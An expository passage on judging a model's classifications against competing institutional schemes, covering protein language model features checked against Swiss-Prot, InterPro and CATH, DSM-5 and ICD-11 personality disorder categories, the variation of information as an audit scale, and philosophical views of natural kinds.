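Some real disagreements are easier to settle because other databases cover the same items. In the Swiss-Prot database, curators label the known parts of proteins, which are chains of amino acids. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) trained SAEs on ESM-2-8M, a small model that learned to fill in hidden amino acids without any labels. Up to 2,548 features per layer matched Swiss-Prot's labels. No features matched when the model's weights were shuffled, so the matches depend on what the model learned.

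Simon and Zou present three features that were also active on proteins without the matching label. The first marks a position in the Nudix box, a short pattern shared by a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the label. The second marks a larger region called a peptidase S1 domain, and was also active on an unlabelled protein. The researchers found the missing pattern or domain listed for both proteins in InterPro, which combines several protein databases. The third feature suggested binding sites in bacterial enzymes, but Simon and Zou left these sites for future work to validate.

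Simon and Zou checked two cases against InterPro and confirmed both, but only in the sense that the pattern or domain was somewhere in the protein, not that it was where the feature was active. They conclude that apparent errors often indicate missing labels, but two selected cases can't establish that. Reviewers on PREreview, a preprint review site, also asked why the Nudix protein had no label, and whether a standard search for similar sequences or Swiss-Prot's automatically labelled companion database would already supply one. If so, the model is still right, but it has found a gap in one database rather than something new about the protein.

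A follow-up, *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* (Silberg, Simon and Zou, 2025), automated the search and identified at least 491 missing labels in CATH, which classifies proteins by shape. This number is much larger, but it depends on how reliably the automatic comparison of structures identifies a missing label.

Jedryszek and colleagues provide a better estimate of how often the labels are at fault, because they include a baseline. Their helix probe had an F1 of 0.41 against Swiss-Prot, which leaves most positions unlabelled, and 0.85 against labels computed for every position from structures predicted by AlphaFold, another AI model. Of the positions that the probe marked as helices but Swiss-Prot did not, 90 percent were helices in the AlphaFold structures, compared with a baseline of 36 percent for all unlabelled positions. For strands, the figures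 were 61 and 10 percent.

Most of the apparent errors were therefore gaps in the labels, although about 39 percent of the apparent errors for strands were probably real mistakes. AlphaFold's predictions aren't fully independent evidence, since both models learned from many of the same known structures.

Some of the low scores come from differences in level of detail. One of Simon and Zou's features was active on just two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision was perfect, but its recall was 0.011. When they counted a domain as found if the feature was active anywhere in it, recall rose to 1. This count is fair for testing whether the feature identifies the domain, but it hides that the feature is inactive across nearly all of the domain.

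In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) found four features that shared an InterPro label but were active on different parts of the same domain. At the layer with the most shared labels, local shape distinguished 78 percent of the features that shared a label.

A feature that matches no known label is not necessarily a discovery. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), a study of models trained on the gene activity of single cells, 41 to 55 percent of features matched no known biological label. At least 95 percent of these were active together with labelled features. However, the researchers had sorted nearly all features into only 6 to 12 groups, so almost any feature would share a group with a labelled one. They conclude that most of the unlabelled features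 are probably not noise, but that this doesn't make them biologically meaningful.

### When two authorities differ

Authorities disagree about the form a personality disorder diagnosis should take. The official system in DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, has ten categories, including narcissistic and borderline personality disorder. Critics object that the categories overlap and have arbitrary thresholds, according to *Facilitating clinical application of a dimensional model for personality disorders*. *Practical implications of ICD-11 personality disorder classifications* explains that ICD-11 drops all the traditional types except borderline. Clinicians using it instead rate how severe the disorder is and describe it with five traits, such as detachment and disinhibition. Swales (2022) points out in *Personality Disorder Diagnoses in ICD-11* that they still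 have to decide whether a patient has a disorder.

DSM-5 also contains an alternative model based on severity and traits, but its severity levels have different names from those in ICD-11. Its "moderate impairment" corresponds to "mild personality disorder" in ICD-11, according to a comparison in *ICD-11 Personality Disorders*. A language model that calls a patient's condition "moderate" could therefore be right under the DSM-5 alternative model and one level too high under ICD-11.

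The choice of classification system can reverse a comparison between models and clinicians. In *Patterns vs. Patients*, Drożdż, Dudzic and colleagues (2025) gave 16 language models and six clinicians the life stories, in Polish, of seven people, three of whom had narcissistic personality disorder. Each model assessed each story three times.

| Answers for the three narcissistic cases | Correct category | Correct severity |
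|---|---|---|
| Language models (144 answers) | 3.5% | 41.0% |
| Clinicians (18 answers) | 33.3% | 22.2% |

The models did much worse than the clinicians by category but better by severity. Neither severity score is impressive, because guessing among the four levels would be right 25 percent of the time. Drożdż and colleagues suspect that the models avoided the word "narcissism" because it implies a judgment. If so, the low score by category reflects the models' wording at least as much as their concepts. Under ICD-11, which has no narcissistic type, never giving that diagnosis is not an error.

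The clinicians' kappa for categories was only 0.11, so their answers can't settle the matter. Patients' later outcomes would be better evidence. *Findings from the Norwegian multicenter study of the DSM-5 alternative model* (Hummelen and Eikenæs, 2026) describes a study that assessed 282 patients under both DSM-5 systems and followed 153 of them for eight years. An auditor could test whether a model's groupings predict patients' later work and social lives better than either system does.

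The standard may soon change as well. The strategy for a future DSM includes a shift toward dimensions, according to Veldmeijer and van Os (2026), in *Do we understand the real-world consequences of a future DSM?*

### Using the distance between schemes as a scale

When two institutions classify the same items, the distance between their schemes offers a scale for judging a model. A suitable measure is the variation of information, which uses the same entropies as NMI:

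*VI*(*U*, *V*) = 2*H*(*U*, *V*) − *H*(*U*) − *H*(*V*)

It is 0 for identical groupings and rises as they diverge. If *M* is the model's grouping and *A* and *B* are the two schemes, the auditor computes

*r* = *VI*(*M*, *A*) / *VI*(*A*, *B*)

An *r* below 1 means the model is closer to scheme *A* than the other institution's scheme is. In that case, the size of the disagreement alone is weak evidence that the model is wrong.

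The main weakness of *r* is that it measures how far the model is from a scheme, not whether the differences make sense. A model that misplaced patients at random could have the same *r* as one that followed a sound alternative. Comparing the model with both schemes helps distinguish these cases. Suppose the schemes are 0.8 bits apart and two models are each 0.5 bits from *A*, so *r* is 0.63 for both. If the first model is 0.5 bits from *B* and the second is 1.2 bits from it, the first is roughly between the two schemes, while the second differs from *A* in ways that *B* mostly doesn't support. The second model needs closer study, although it could be right where both institutions are wrong.

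The scale can also be too strict or too lenient. Institutions that copy from each other will have similar schemes, which makes a model's differences from them look large by comparison. If different clinicians apply the two schemes, their disagreements add to the distance between the schemes and make the model look better, so the same clinicians should apply both. The auditor should also compare groupings with similar numbers of classes, since the variation of information tends to rise with the number of classes.

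Correlations can serve the same purpose for traits. *Integration of the ICD-11 and DSM-5 Dimensional Systems for Personality Disorders* compares 677 outpatients' answers to questionnaires for the two systems. After correction for measurement error, the correlations for four shared traits were between 0.84 and 0.93. If a model's trait ratings correlated with ICD-11's in that range after the same correction, they would be about as close to ICD-11 as DSM-5's are. This comparison covers only the two trait systems, not DSM-5's official categories.

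### Can a scheme be a standard at all?

How much any of these distances matters depends on what a class is. On one view, some classes, which philosophers call natural kinds, follow divisions that exist whether or not anyone classifies them. The usual example is gold, whose atoms all have 79 protons. A plausible medical example is tuberculosis, which is caused by a small group of related bacteria. For such classes, an auditor can count a disagreement as the model's error once the reading method and the labels have passed their tests.

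One objection is that few institutional classes are natural kinds with sharp boundaries, as gold is. Many diseases shade into one another, and nothing in nature corresponds to "other and unspecified anemias". The philosopher Richard Boyd argued that a kind doesn't need a sharp boundary, only a cluster of properties that some mechanism tends to keep together. His account answers part of the objection and suggests testing whether the members of a class share properties that the scheme's makers didn't use to define it. An auditor would judge a model only against the classes that pass this test, so the evidence for those classes would come from outside the scheme.

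John Dupré argues in *The Disorder of Things* (1993) that nature has many real divisions, which cut across one another. Which division is right depends on the purpose. Botanists long placed garlic in the lily family, and a cook who ignored this wasn't making a mistake. For an audit, this means choosing the purpose first and then a scheme that serves it. Departing from the SIC may improve a model for investors if the model's groups fit stock returns better.

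A stated purpose gives an auditor something to test. If the aim is to find earlier inventions, a model has to find relevant ones, and calling patent classes administrative doesn't excuse a model if nobody has checked the patents it places close together. This makes Dupré's view the most practical of the three for an auditor, provided that the auditor states the purpose before seeing the results. Otherwise, as critics can point out, someone could invent a purpose to excuse any grouping, and no model would ever fail.

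Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, in *Sorting Things Out* (1999), study classes as products of institutional work. Their cases include the ICD, a classification of nursing tasks, and the racial categories of apartheid South Africa. Committees negotiate the classes, staff apply them under pressure, and the results affect people who had no say. On this view, a model's agreement with a scheme mainly shows that it has learned an institution's practice, and close agreement with apartheid's categories would itself be a reason for concern. An audit should therefore record who defined each class, for what use, and whom a wrong assignment harms.

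Under this approach, a model can still be wrong about the world, because people can make a class and still base it on observation. Bowker and Star needn't deny that a patient with tuberculosis carries the bacteria whatever a committee decides. The degrees on a thermometer are a human convention too, yet a thermometer can give a false reading. An auditor can learn from Bowker and Star's history of a class why its boundary is where it is, but still needs evidence about the patients to judge whether a model is right to draw the boundary elsewhere.
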